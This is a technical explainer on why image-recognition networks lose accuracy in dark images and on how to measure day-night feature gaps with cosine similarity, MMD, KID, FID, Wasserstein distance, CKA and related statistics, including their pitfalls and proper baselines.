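A network can miss edges in dark images because a bias suited to daylight does not shrink with the pixel values. For example, a filter might subtract the left pixel from the right one and add a bias of −15. By day, an edge between values of 60 and 100 gives 40 − 15 = 25. If darkness reduces both values to a quarter, the same edge gives 10 − 15 = −5. A ReLU sets this negative result to zero, so the edge vanishes from the feature map.

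Noise makes an edge filter that compares two pixels respond where there is no edge. Suppose each pixel on a blank wall has a typical error of 12. The difference between two pixels then has a typical error of 12 × √2, or about 17, so the filter will respond at nearly one position in five even though the wall has no edges. Brightening the image before it enters the network restores real edges but also enlarges the false ones. Real filters often combine more pixels, which averages out some of the noise.

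Loh and Chan tested older programs that search for objects using hand-designed rules about edges and regions. Noise added false edges, and dark objects blended into their backgrounds. Removing noise with BM3D, a standard method, raised the share of objects found by one edge-based program from 53.0% to 54.9%. The share fell from 34.3% to 31.1% for a program that groups similar pixels, because the denoising left box-shaped marks on the image.

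In *Instance Segmentation in the Dark*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2023) examined how noise in dark images affects the layers of a trained network. They collected paired images for the Low-light Instance Segmentation (LIS) dataset, in which the task is to outline each object separately. Noise filled the feature maps of dark images in the early layers. The deep layers responded more weakly to objects, and the network missed more of them.

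Part of the trouble lies in how the network shrinks its feature maps. At certain points ResNet keeps one position out of every four and discards the other three, so it throws away the neighbours that could have averaged out the noise. To measure the result, Chen and colleagues added up the squared distances between the feature maps of a clean image x and its noisy version x′ over the network's stages:

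D = Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖²

Averaging each block of 3 × 3 positions before shrinking the feature map lowered D, the measure of feature disturbance, from 1.53 to 1.45 and raised average precision on dark images from 38.0 to 38.5. A learned filter, which smooths flat areas more than edges, lowered D to 1.37 and raised precision to 39.3. Noise in the features therefore reduces accuracy somewhat, but even the best filter removed only about a tenth of the disturbance. Lin, Anantrasirichai and Bull (2024), in *Multi-Scale Denoising in the Feature Space for Low-Light Instance Segmentation*, add that real noise affects coarse and fine feature maps differently, so they gave each layer its own learned weights.

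In the dark images that Loh and Chan show, the strongest responses in ResNet-50's last feature maps often fall on a light source instead of the object, and in several of these images the network gives the wrong answer. In bright images, the strongest responses more often fell on some other object. These are selected examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

### Stored averages that stop fitting

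Many convolutional networks, including the ResNets in these experiments, use batch normalisation, which keeps the responses of each channel in a standard range. It subtracts a mean μ from each response z, divides by a standard deviation σ, and then applies a learned scale γ and offset β:

output = γ · (z − μ) / σ + β

During training, the network computes μ and σ from the current batch of images and keeps a running average of each. With the usual settings, each new batch contributes a tenth of the updated average. These averages are fixed after training, as *An Efficient Domain-Incremental Learning Approach to Drive in All Weather Conditions* (2022) explains, and they can harm performance if new images differ from the training images.

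Suppose a batch normalization layer has a stored mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 for one channel, with γ = 1 and β = 0. In daylight, two objects produce responses of 14 and 6, which the layer normalizes to +1 and −1. If darkness cuts all responses to a quarter, the same objects produce 3.5 and 1.5, which become about −1.6 and −2.1. The ReLU that follows sets both to zero, which erases the difference between the objects in this channel. Normalizing with the correct night values, a mean of 2.5 and a standard deviation of 1, would again give +1 and −1.

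One way to test this is to recompute μ and σ from the dark images and leave the rest of the network unchanged. *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* introduced this method, called AdaBN. Lengyel and colleagues tried a version that recomputes the values from each batch of test images as it arrives. On CODaN, this version raised night accuracy from 48.31% to 55.55%. Its daytime accuracy was 79.72%, and the day-night gap fell from 32.1 to 24.2 percentage points. The mismatch in stored values therefore explains about a quarter of the gap in that network, provided that the batches are large and contain a balanced mix of objects.

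The same correction helped much less on street scenes, raising mIoU from 34.1 to 36.3 on the Nighttime Driving dataset and from 30.6 to 31.3 on Dark Zurich, another set of night images. A single mean and variance per channel may fit poorly when an image contains both headlights and black shadows. Recomputing these statistics also can't separate signal from noise, since it rescales both.

Standardising images before they enter the network does not close the day-night gap. When Lengyel and colleagues trained and tested their network on standardised images, it scored only about 42% at night and 63% by day.

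A local correction might suit uneven lighting better. Divisive normalisation divides each response in the network by a measure of the activity around it, calculated from the current image. *Image Segmentation via Divisive Normalization* reports that four such layers raised the Cityscapes networks' night score from 0.24 to 0.29 and their day score from 0.75 to 0.77. The night score of the CARLA networks, which had already trained on some night images, rose only from 0.31 to 0.33. Local normalisation and night training images seem to fix some of the same problem, but most of the gap between day and night scores remains even with both.

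*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) warns that networks with batch normalisation can lose more accuracy when the data changes than networks with other kinds of normalisation. The averages that batch normalisation stores can widen the day-night gap, but a network can have the gap without them. Swin-T lost accuracy on dark videos even though it uses layer normalisation, which calculates means and variances afresh for each input and stores none.

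### Transformers and large pre-trained encoders

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks designed before 2020. Replacing them with transformers did not solve the problem at first. Chen and colleagues trained several networks on ordinary COCO images and tested them on dark photographs straight from the camera. Average precision was 19.8 with a ResNet-50 encoder, 20.7 with Swin-T, a transformer, and 23.7 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional design. All three scores are low, but measuring each gap would require the same networks' scores on the well-lit photographs.

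Large encoders trained on far more varied images may behave differently. In their paper on *PixIE*, a method for brightening dark pictures, Lin, Han and colleagues (2026) examined a small version of DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels on a very large image collection. They compared its features for clean and dark versions of the same picture in each of its 12 layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. One comparison isolated noise by matching the dark image's brightness to the clean one's, another isolated dimming, and a third combined the two. Similarity rose with depth, so the later layers removed much of the difference that darkness had caused in the earlier ones.

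Chen and colleagues saw nearly the opposite in their convolutional network, where deep responses to objects faded. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because cosine similarity doesn't measure the size of a response. A feature that kept its direction but became much weaker would still have a similarity of 1. Deep features of unrelated pictures may also be more alike than early features are, which would raise the similarity even if the network worked no better in the dark. Lin and colleagues did not test how well DINOv3 recognises objects from these features.

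The researchers compared DINOv3 with three other large models and found that its deepest features changed least. They rightly warn that similarity values from different models aren't directly comparable, so the ranking is hard to interpret. Stability also has a drawback. When they used DINOv3's features to guide the restoration of dark pictures, the first four layers worked better than the last four, probably because the deep layers had discarded fine detail along with the noise.

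### Lost accuracy on the same scenes

The paired photographs in LIS allow a more direct comparison of the explanations. Chen and colleagues trained the same kind of network, with a ResNet-50 encoder, on different versions of 1,561 scenes and tested it on 669 others.

| Training images | Test images | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Well-lit, ordinary | Well-lit, ordinary | 48.1 |
| Well-lit, ordinary | Dark, RAW | 31.6 |
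| Dark, RAW | Dark, RAW | 39.0 |
| Dark, ordinary | Dark, ordinary | 35.5 |

The network trained on well-lit pictures lost 16.5 points on dark images. Training on dark RAW images recovered 7.4 of those points, or 45%. This is a fair estimate of how much of the loss came from mismatched training, though it is slightly confounded because switching to RAW images changed the format as well as the light. The other 9.1 points were still lost even when the training and test images matched.

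Most of the recovery was possible without dark photographs. When Chen and colleagues converted the well-lit training pictures into artificial RAW images and added realistic sensor noise, the network scored 38.0, a point below the one trained on real dark images. The conversion alone gave 33.8 and the noise alone 35.1. The training set had lacked the look of dark images. More labelled scenes photographed in the dark would have added little, at least in this test, where the dark scenes contained the same things as the bright ones. Simulating a sensor can't reproduce the changes in what real streets contain after nightfall.

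Lost information accounts for at most the remaining 9.1 points. Some of that information is lost inside the camera. Ordinary dark pictures with 8 bits per colour gave a score of 35.5, compared with 39.0 for 14-bit RAW images. Reducing the RAW images to 8 bits also gave 35.5, while reducing them to 10 bits gave 38.6.

Part of the 9.1-point gap arose because the network failed to use information that was still in the dark images. With noise-resistant layers, and training that made the features of each clean and noisy pair more similar, the network reached 42.7 on the same images, a gain of 3.7 points. The images must already have contained the information behind that gain. The same changes also improved results on ordinary COCO images by 1.7 points, so the gap probably shrank by less than 3.7 points.

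Newer work has found usable information in even darker images. *Dark3R* (2026) works out camera positions and the three-dimensional shape of a scene from a set of RAW photographs. It adapts large models made for well-lit images, using pairs of noisy and clean photographs, and works at signal-to-noise ratios below −4 decibels, where the noise is stronger than the signal and conventional methods fail. However, it can use many views of each scene, while a detector that has to name an object from one dark frame has much less information.

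## Measuring the gap by comparing features

The feature gap has no single value, because the result depends on the encoder, the layer, the formula and even the number of images. Measuring it takes five steps:

1. Choose an encoder and one of its layers.
2. Run the well-lit and dark images through the encoder and save one feature vector per image.
3. Normalise the vectors, or decide not to.
4. Compute a distance between the two sets.
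5. Compute the same distance between two sets of daytime images, as a baseline.

Finding out why a particular detector fails at night requires features from that detector, but an outside encoder is good enough for describing how two collections of photographs differ. Early layers respond to edges, grain and colour, while late layers respond more to whole objects. If the chosen layer produces feature maps, averaging each map over the image gives one number per map but discards where in the image each response occurred.

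The day and night images need the same preparation. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which resizing and compression alone significantly changed a feature distance. If the day pictures are JPEGs and the night pictures come from RAW files, the distance will reflect the difference in format as well as the difference in lighting.

Normalising usually means dividing each vector by its length, or standardising each feature with a mean and standard deviation. The mean and standard deviation should come from the day images and apply to both sets. Standardising the night features with their own statistics would remove any difference in average and spread, which is much of what the measurement is meant to detect. Dividing by length hides any weakening of the responses, such as Chen and colleagues saw in their network's deep layers. Later layers in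 a trained network receive the features without this normalisation, so the distance is worth computing without it too.

### Distances for paired images

With paired images, each scene i has a well-lit feature vector xᵢ and a dark one yᵢ. Two simple measures compare them, and researchers average the results over all pairs:

cosine similarity = (xᵢ · yᵢ) / (‖xᵢ‖ ‖yᵢ‖)

L2 distance = ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖

Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors. L2 distance depends on them, so doubling all of a network's features doubles the distances. For vectors of length 1 the two measures are equivalent, since the squared L2 distance equals 2(1 − cosine similarity). Neither measure needs many images. If the similarity varies between scenes with a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 pairs gives a standard error of 0.01.

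In *Similarity Min-Max* (2023), Luo, Wang and colleagues built a training method around cosine similarity. They first trained a program to darken daytime images so that their features were as dissimilar as possible to those of the originals. They then trained the recognition network to make the features of each original and its darkened version more similar. Both stages needed extra constraints, because the program could otherwise minimize similarity by outputting a black rectangle, and the network could maximize it by outputting the same features for every image.

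A network that works well by day can fail completely at night even if its day and night features are highly similar. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, and the final layer classifies the image as "bicycle" if the second is positive and "car" if it is negative. The table shows two ways darkness might change the features.

| | Day | Night A | Night B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (2, 1) |
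| Car | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (2, −1) |
| Cosine similarity to day | | 0.995 | 0.934 |
| L2 distance from day | | 1 | 8 |
| Can the final layer tell them apart? | Yes | No | Yes |

Both measures rank the two nights in the wrong order. Night A's features are almost perfectly similar to the day features, but the bicycle and the car have identical features, so no final layer could separate them. In night B the features move eight times as far, yet the network still classifies both objects correctly.

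This happens because the first number is large for every image and doesn't depend on the class. By day, the bicycle and the car already have a cosine similarity of 0.980 to each other, so 0.995 is not as high as it seems. Subtracting the average day vector, (10, 0), makes the failure in night A easier to see, because the bicycle then moves from (0, 1) to (0, 0) and loses everything that distinguished it from a car. But subtraction doesn't make night B look harmless, because the shift there is still four times the distance between the classes. Judging a shift requires knowing which directions the final layer uses.

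Another option is to find the day image whose feature vector is closest to that of each night image, and count how often the two images show the same scene. EgoNight's night-to-day retrieval task does something similar with places. This tests whether the features still distinguish one scene from another, which an average similarity does not.

### Distances for unpaired sets

With unpaired images, researchers have to compare the whole set of daytime feature vectors with the whole set of nighttime ones. The crudest measure is the distance between the two means, ‖μ_day − μ_night‖, which doesn't capture any difference in how the vectors are distributed around those means.

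Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) goes further by using a kernel k(x, y), a function that scores how similar two vectors are. Its square is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E is an average, x and x′ are features of two random day images, and y and y′ are features of two random night images. The first two terms measure how alike images are within each set, and the last measures how alike they are across the sets. If day and night features have the same distribution, the terms cancel.

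What MMD ignores depends on the kernel. With the plain product x · y, it reduces to the distance between means. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. But the kernel's sensitivity to distance depends on its width σ. At a distance of 5σ the kernel is below 0.00001, so vectors 5σ and 50σ apart count as almost equally dissimilar. Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, warn that this rapid decay causes problems when vectors have many components. They prefer the rational quadratic kernel, (1 + ‖x − y‖² / 2α)^(−α), which decays more slowly.

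For m day images and n night images, the standard estimate is

MMD² ≈ Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) / m(m−1) + Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) / n(n−1) − 2 Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ) / mn

Leaving out each image's comparison with itself makes the estimate unbiased, meaning it is right on average for any number of images. With few images, a single estimate can still be far too high or too low, and can even be negative.

The kernel distance, or Kernel Inception Distance (KID), is the squared MMD that Bińkowski and colleagues proposed for judging image generators. It uses features from Inception-v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and the kernel

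k(x, y) = (x · y / d + 1)³

where d is the number of features. This kernel has no width to tune. It compares the means, covariances and skewness of the two sets and ignores any finer differences. In their experiments, the researchers averaged 100 estimates from random subsets of 1,000 images.

The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together:

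d² = ‖μ_day − μ_night‖² + Tr(Σ_day + Σ_night − 2(Σ_day Σ_night)^(1/2))

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the version that uses Inception features, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). They took 2,048 features per image from the network's last pooling layer and used 50,000 generated images to compute the statistics for generated data. FID rose steadily as they added noise, blur, black rectangles and other damage to photographs of faces, but they did not test darkening.

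The formula is exact only if both clouds follow a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. Jayasumana and colleagues tested Inception features of 30,000 COCO images for normality, and all three statistical tests rejected it. They also built a two-dimensional example in which the Fréchet distance fails. They compared a round cloud with a set of four clusters, which they moved steadily apart while shrinking each one to keep the set's overall mean and covariance fixed. The Fréchet distance stayed at 0.0 throughout, while MMD rose at every step. Night features could plausibly split into clusters too, for instance into lit and unlit scenes.

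The Wasserstein distance measures how far one cloud would have to move to turn into the other. Its general form is

W_p = (min E‖x − y‖^p)^(1/p)

where the minimum is over all ways of matching day vectors with night vectors. With p = 1 it is the average distance moved. With p = 2 it equals the Fréchet distance if both clouds are normal. The Wasserstein distance takes in every difference between the distributions, including the four clusters, but it treats movement in a direction the final layer ignores like any other. It also needs a great many images. In the worst case, its error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−1/d) with n images and d features, so halving the error with 10 features takes about 1,000 times as many images. Real features usually vary in far fewer directions than they have components, which helps, and reducing them to a few dimensions first helps more. The price is that any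 difference outside those dimensions disappears.

A last option is to train a classifier to tell day features from night features and test it on images it has not seen. Researchers often convert its error rate ε into a distance, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 for guessing and 2 for perfect classification. The conversion assumes equal numbers of day and night images. With 1,000 test images, the accuracy has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The training set also needs to be large, because a classifier with more features than training images can memorise those images.

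Once the classifier can separate the two clouds, this score does not depend on how far apart they are. A single feature can produce a perfect score even if its change doesn't harm recognition. In night B above, the first number alone (10 by day, 2 at night) always identifies the time of day, yet the network's recognition is no worse. Two sets of day images can also be easy to separate, as when a classifier sorted Caltech-256 and Bing images by source almost perfectly.

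### Equal means, different spreads

Darkness often weakens a network's responses, which can shrink a cloud of features without moving its centre. Suppose the day set consists of the vectors (3, 0), (−3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the night set of (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Both means are (0, 0). Treating the four points as the complete distribution in each case gives these results:

| Measure | Result |
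|---|---|
| Distance between means | 0 |
| MMD², Gaussian kernel with σ = 2 | 0.44 |
| MMD², kernel used in KID | 24 |
| Squared Fréchet distance | 4 |
| Wasserstein distance, p = 1 | 2 |
| Best straight-line classifier | 6 of 8 correct |
| Best circular classifier | 8 of 8 correct |

The two coordinates are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of 4.5 by day and 0.5 at night, so each contributes (√4.5 − √0.5)² = 2 to the Fréchet distance. The Wasserstein distance is 2 because each day vector has to move two units towards the centre.

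The distance between means does not detect the change at all, and a straight-line classifier detects only part of it. A circle of radius 2 around the centre separates the sets perfectly, so a day-night classifier that performs badly may just have a boundary of the wrong shape. If the vectors come in pairs, with (3, 0) matching (1, 0) and so on, cosine similarity also fails to detect the change because it is 1 for every pair. Dividing each vector by its length would make the two sets identical and reduce every distance in the table to zero.

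Such shrinkage can matter a great deal, since a filter with a bias suited to daylight may stop responding.

### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the arrangement of a set of images instead of matching individual vectors. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to compare the layers of different networks. CKA measures the similarity between every pair of images in one set of features, does the same in the other set, and compares the two tables of similarities. For day and night, CKA is high if scenes with similar features by day also have similar features at night.

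Let X hold the day features and Y the night features, with one row per scene and the mean of each column subtracted. The usual linear version is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries in a matrix. The result lies between 0 and 1. The rows have to refer to the same scenes in the same order, so CKA needs paired images.

CKA stays the same when all of a network's features are shifted, rotated, or uniformly rescaled. This is useful for comparing two separately trained networks, because their features have no common coordinates. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA could match corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starting points, which several earlier measures failed to do. It would suit comparing a network trained on daytime images with one trained on nighttime images.

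A single network processing dark images is a different case, because its later layers do not adjust when the features they receive are shifted, rotated or rescaled. In the example with different spreads, each night vector is a third of its day partner, so CKA between the paired sets is exactly 1. A low CKA is therefore a sign that darkness has changed how the scenes' features are arranged relative to each other, but a high CKA does not show that the network still works on dark images.

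Standard CKA also needs far more images than its formula suggests. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for its value when the two sets of features are random and unrelated. If both sets have P features and N images, it simplifies to

CKA ≈ P / (P + N + 1)

The correct value would be 0. The table shows the approximate value for a vector of 512 features and for an unpooled feature map of 50,176 features (256 channels on a 14 × 14 grid).

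| Number of image pairs | 512 features | 50,176 features |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

A CKA of 0.9 between day and night feature maps might not show that the features are similar if it comes from a typical paired dataset of a few hundred scenes. Murphy and colleagues recommend a debiased version, which removes the effect of each image's similarity to itself and ranges from −1 to 1. In their tests with random matrices, it stayed near zero no matter how many features they added.

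They also recommend computing CKA again after shuffling the rows of one matrix, which in a day-night comparison would match each day scene with the wrong night scene. When they compared image networks with magnetic recordings of brain activity, standard CKA was the same for shuffled and correctly matched data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026), a study of language models, found that adding random noise to features raised standard CKA, while debiased CKA reflected the loss of structure. Dark images are noisy, so standard CKA could make a network look more stable in the dark than it is.

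Debiasing does not correct the error introduced when researchers sample only some of a layer's features. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) proposes a further correction for this error. Murphy and colleagues also cite work in which researchers deliberately changed a network's features and could alter CKA almost at will without affecting what the network did.

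### The day-against-day baseline

Two random samples of daytime images never have exactly the same features, so the distance between them is rarely zero. This sampling error can be large. If each of 512 features has a variance of 1, the expected squared distance between the means of two samples from the same distribution is

512 × (1/m + 1/n)

The squared distance expected from sampling alone is 10.2 with 100 images in each sample and 0.1 with 10,000. A squared distance of 10 between 100 day and 100 night images would therefore not be evidence of a gap.

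The Fréchet distance has a severe form of this problem because it can never be negative. When the true distance is zero, any sampling error pushes the estimate up. Bińkowski and colleagues compared the training and test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, which should have nearly the same distribution. FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000 images and was falling as more were added, while KID was essentially zero with 2,000. Jayasumana and colleagues found that a reliable FID for one image generator required more than 20,000 images, partly because the covariance matrix of 2,048 features has about four million entries.

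Night test sets are rarely that large. CODaN has 2,500 night test images, and the two street-scene sets that Luo and colleagues used to test their method have 50 and 151. With so few images, KID or another unbiased MMD is a better choice than FID. *M3-Score* (2026), which evaluates generated medical images, also recommends KID over FID for small samples. MMD is also faster. Jayasumana and colleagues timed it at 0.07 seconds on 30,000 vectors of 2,048 features, compared with 7 seconds for the Fréchet distance.

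To account for sampling error, every day-night distance should appear next to a day-day distance computed with the same encoder, layer, normalisation, formula and number of images. For CODaN's test set, this would mean splitting the 2,500 day images into two random halves of 1,250, then measuring the distance between the halves and the distance from one half to 1,250 night images. Repeating the split many times shows how much both distances vary. Only the amount by which the day-night distance exceeds the day-day distance is evidence of a feature gap.

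Using equal numbers of images is necessary, but it isn't enough for the Fréchet distance, because the size of its error also depends on the distributions, and night features may well have a different spread from day features. Bińkowski and colleagues constructed a case with 2,048 features in which the distance reliably ranked two distributions in the wrong order, even when estimated from 50,000 samples. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) proposes computing FID at several sample sizes and extrapolating to an infinite number of images. This greatly reduces the error but still assumes normal distributions, so the distance for the four moving clusters would remain zero.

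Random halves of one dataset share streets, cameras and weather, while unpaired day and night sets usually differ in all three. A stricter baseline is therefore the distance between day images from two different cities or collections. If that distance is as large as the day-night distance, darkness may contribute little to the day-night distance. For paired images, a suitable baseline is a second daytime photograph of each scene, which shows how much the features change when a cloud or a pedestrian passes. The similarity between different day scenes is also worth reporting, as in the example of the bicycle and the car.

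A permutation test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce the measured distance between day and night features, or a larger one. It pools the day and night images, shuffles their labels many times, and counts how often the distance is at least as large as the original. With enough images, even a trivial difference gives a low probability, so a low probability doesn't mean the gap is large.

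Even with a baseline, an FID or MMD value means little by itself. *On Understanding the Role of Deep Feature Spaces* (2024) notes that competing image generators now often differ by fewer than five FID points and that it is unclear what such differences mean. An MMD of 0.02 is no easier to interpret, and it cannot be compared with an MMD from another encoder or kernel.

### Why t-SNE and UMAP plots are not measurements

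Papers on night vision often include a map like Loh and Chan's, in which day and night images form separate clusters. Most of these maps are made with t-SNE or a similar method, UMAP. They show which images are neighbours, but the distance between clusters does not measure how much day and night features differ.

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. For each image i, it gives every other image j a weight of

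exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²)

and scales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then moves points around on the page until similar probabilities, computed from the positions on the page, match the original ones as closely as possible. The width σᵢ is different for each image. The method widens it in sparse regions and narrows it in dense ones, so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, a setting called perplexity. As a result, a tight cluster and a loose one can end up the same size on the page. In the example with different spreads, this step would remove much of the difference between day and night.

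Large distances are preserved even less well. Once two images are far apart, the weight between them is practically zero and hardly changes if they move twice as far apart, so the method does little to put distant clusters at the right distance from each other. UMAP has much the same weakness, because it builds a network of nearest neighbours, also with a local scale for each point, and arranges that network on the page. The flat page is also a limit, because at most three points on it can all be equally far from each other, while a 512-dimensional space allows 513.

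The t-SNE plot also depends on factors unrelated to lighting. Changing the perplexity can split a cluster or merge two, and a low perplexity can produce apparent clusters from random noise. A different random starting point can rearrange the whole plot. Plots made before and after a change to a network come from separate runs, so clusters that are closer together in the second plot do not prove that the features are closer.

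Plots are still useful for finding effects worth measuring. Jayasumana and colleagues used t-SNE to show that Inception features form several clusters, then ran formal tests on the original vectors. Luo and colleagues plotted CODaN's day, night and artificially darkened images with the cars highlighted in colour. The darkened cars lay near the real night cars, and training appeared to bring day and night closer together. They measured the second effect with the MMD between day and night features, which fell from 0.020 to 0.014.

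### How much the choice of encoder matters

Even an unbiased measure can rank image generators wrongly if its features miss the relevant difference. Jayasumana and colleagues compared a full image generator with a version they had stopped early. Human raters preferred the full generator's pictures in 92.5% of comparisons, but FID and KID both gave the stopped version the better score. An MMD computed with features from OpenAI's CLIP encoder, which was trained on 400 million captioned images, ranked the full generator higher, as the raters had. KID is itself an unbiased MMD, so its Inception features were probably a large part of the problem, although the two measures also used different kernels.

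*Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (March 2026) shows the same dependence for night images. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues took 40 clear-day street photographs from ACDC, a dataset of driving scenes in difficult conditions, and used four image generators from 2025 to turn each one into a night scene. They then measured how close the generated scenes were to real night photographs in the features of CLIP and DINOv3.

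They used the relative Mahalanobis distance, which compares a single image with a set. For an image with features x, and real night images with mean μ and covariance Σ, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance is

d_night(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

It measures how unusual x would be among the night images, counting a deviation more heavily in directions where they vary little. The relative version subtracts the same distance to a larger set of fog, rain, snow and night images together:

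d_rel(x) = d_night(x) − d_all(x)

The subtraction is meant to cancel what all street scenes have in common. Averaging this distance over images doesn't measure variety, so a generator that repeatedly produced the same convincing night scene would score well.

Ruck and colleagues also gave each original image and its night version to three vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. They asked the models whether the night looked real and the scene was otherwise unchanged.

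| Night images from | CLIP distance | DINOv3 distance | Accepted by judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-Image-1 | 130.3 | 223.8 | 84.0% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | 135.0 | 179.8 | 95.8% |
| Alibaba Qwen Image Edit Plus | 185.0 | 216.5 | 95.8% |
| Flux Kontext | 219.8 | 188.6 | 17.6% |
| Real night photographs | 2.0 | 2.4 | 100% |

OpenAI's generator was the closest to real night in CLIP features and the furthest in DINOv3 features. Flux was last with CLIP and second with DINOv3, although the judges rejected more than four fifths of its pictures. Joining the two feature vectors produced another order, with OpenAI first, Flux second and Qwen last. With only 40 images per generator, the small difference between OpenAI and Gemini in CLIP could easily be chance, but OpenAI's move from first to last is harder to explain that way.

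Averaged over fog, rain, snow and night, all four generators came closer to real images than two older rule-based programs, with both CLIP and DINOv3 as the encoder. Ruck and colleagues describe the two encoders' rankings as consistent, but the order of the generators at night depends on the encoder. The order differs even in the averages, where OpenAI ranks first with CLIP and Qwen ranks first with DINOv3.

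The distances may disagree with the judges because overall colour and brightness dominate the features of both encoders, as Ruck and colleagues suspect. All three judges rejected some almost completely black pictures by Flux, but these had fairly low distances (92 to 142), apparently because extreme darkness in itself brings an image's features closer to those of real night scenes. All three accepted some pictures by Gemini and Qwen with visible streets and believable lamps, although their distances were 337 to 406. These are extreme cases, because Ruck and colleagues picked the pictures on which the two methods disagreed most.

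The judges are also an imperfect standard, since they agreed only moderately with each other and no people rated the images. Their task was easier for real photographs, because they were given a single picture and did not have to check whether the scene had changed. An image that a vision-language model rates as convincing might still be a poor substitute for a real night image when testing a pedestrian detector.

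The baseline in this study may make the generators seem worse than they are. The real night photographs come from the same dataset as the ones that define "night", while the generated images show streets photographed by day, with daytime traffic. Testing real night photographs from another dataset would show how much of the distance comes from the streets. Ratios to the baseline can also mislead. The best artificial fog had a larger distance than the best artificial rain (14.5 against 9.1), but it was only 4.5 times as far away as real fog, while the rain was 45 times as far away as real rain. The rain's ratio was so high because real rain had a baseline of 0.2, which is close enough to zero to inflate any ratio.

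The number of images may also have affected the DINOv3 results. The 3,566 real images covered four conditions, an average of fewer than 900 each, while DINOv3 produces 1,024 features. A covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the formula works only after the matrix is adjusted, and the distances then depend partly on that adjustment.

Encoders do not always disagree this strongly. *Retrieval-Seeded Diffusion for Semantic Flow Models* (2026) compares ways of generating images in nine settings, using a Fréchet distance on features from DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3, and an MMD on CLIP features. Its own method came first in all nine settings by the DINOv2 measure and in eight by the CLIP measure. The exception involved a generator that works with DINOv2 features, so the paper treats CLIP as the more independent measure for that generator. The same caution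 applies to methods that train a network to make day and dark features alike. A smaller distance in that network's own features is partly a result of what it was trained to do, so an encoder that took no part in the training gives a fairer check.

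## Whether feature distance predicts lost accuracy

Labelling a night test set is expensive because annotators have to mark every pedestrian, including those they can barely see. Feature distance can be computed from unlabelled images, so if it reliably predicted the loss in accuracy, a carmaker could use each night's recordings to judge how far to trust a detector.

Learning theory gives this idea some support. A standard result limits the error ε that a classifier h can make on new data:

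ε_night(h) ≤ ε_day(h) + d(day, night) + λ

Here d is a distance based on how much classifiers of the same kind can disagree on the two sets of images, so it is neither the Fréchet distance nor MMD. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined day and night error that any single classifier of that kind could reach. The formula only sets an upper limit, so a large distance allows a large loss of accuracy but doesn't require one. In addition, λ generally can't be estimated without test labels (*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, 2026). Whether feature distance predicts lost accuracy therefore has to be tested by experiment.

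### Predicting accuracy from artificial changes

Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 12 kinds of object in COCO images. They made 1,600 altered copies of a second labelled set. In each copy they pasted the objects onto a new background and applied three changes from a set of six that included rotation, brightness and colour. The labels stayed the same, so they could measure the network's accuracy on every copy and compare it with the Fréchet distance between that copy's features and those of the training images. The rank correlation was about −0.91, where −1 would mean accuracy always fell as distance rose. A small network for handwritten digits gave about the same correlation.

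Next, they fitted a straight line to these results and used it to predict accuracy on three real datasets.

| Test set | Accuracy predicted from distance | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PASCAL | 83.87% | 86.13% |
| ImageNet | 83.19% | 88.83% |
| Caltech | 79.77% | 93.40% |

Predicted accuracy falls as feature distance grows, so it was lowest for Caltech, the dataset furthest from the training images, and highest for PASCAL, the nearest. The actual accuracies were in the opposite order. Three datasets are too few to establish a trend, and the predictions for PASCAL and ImageNet were nearly equal. But the prediction for Caltech was far too low, because its photographs show prominent objects on simple backgrounds, which makes them unlike COCO's but easy to recognize.

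A small neural network given the distance, the means and a summary of the covariances predicted accuracy with a typical error of 3.0 points, compared with 8.6 for the straight line. The features evidently contain information about accuracy that is lost when they are reduced to a single distance.

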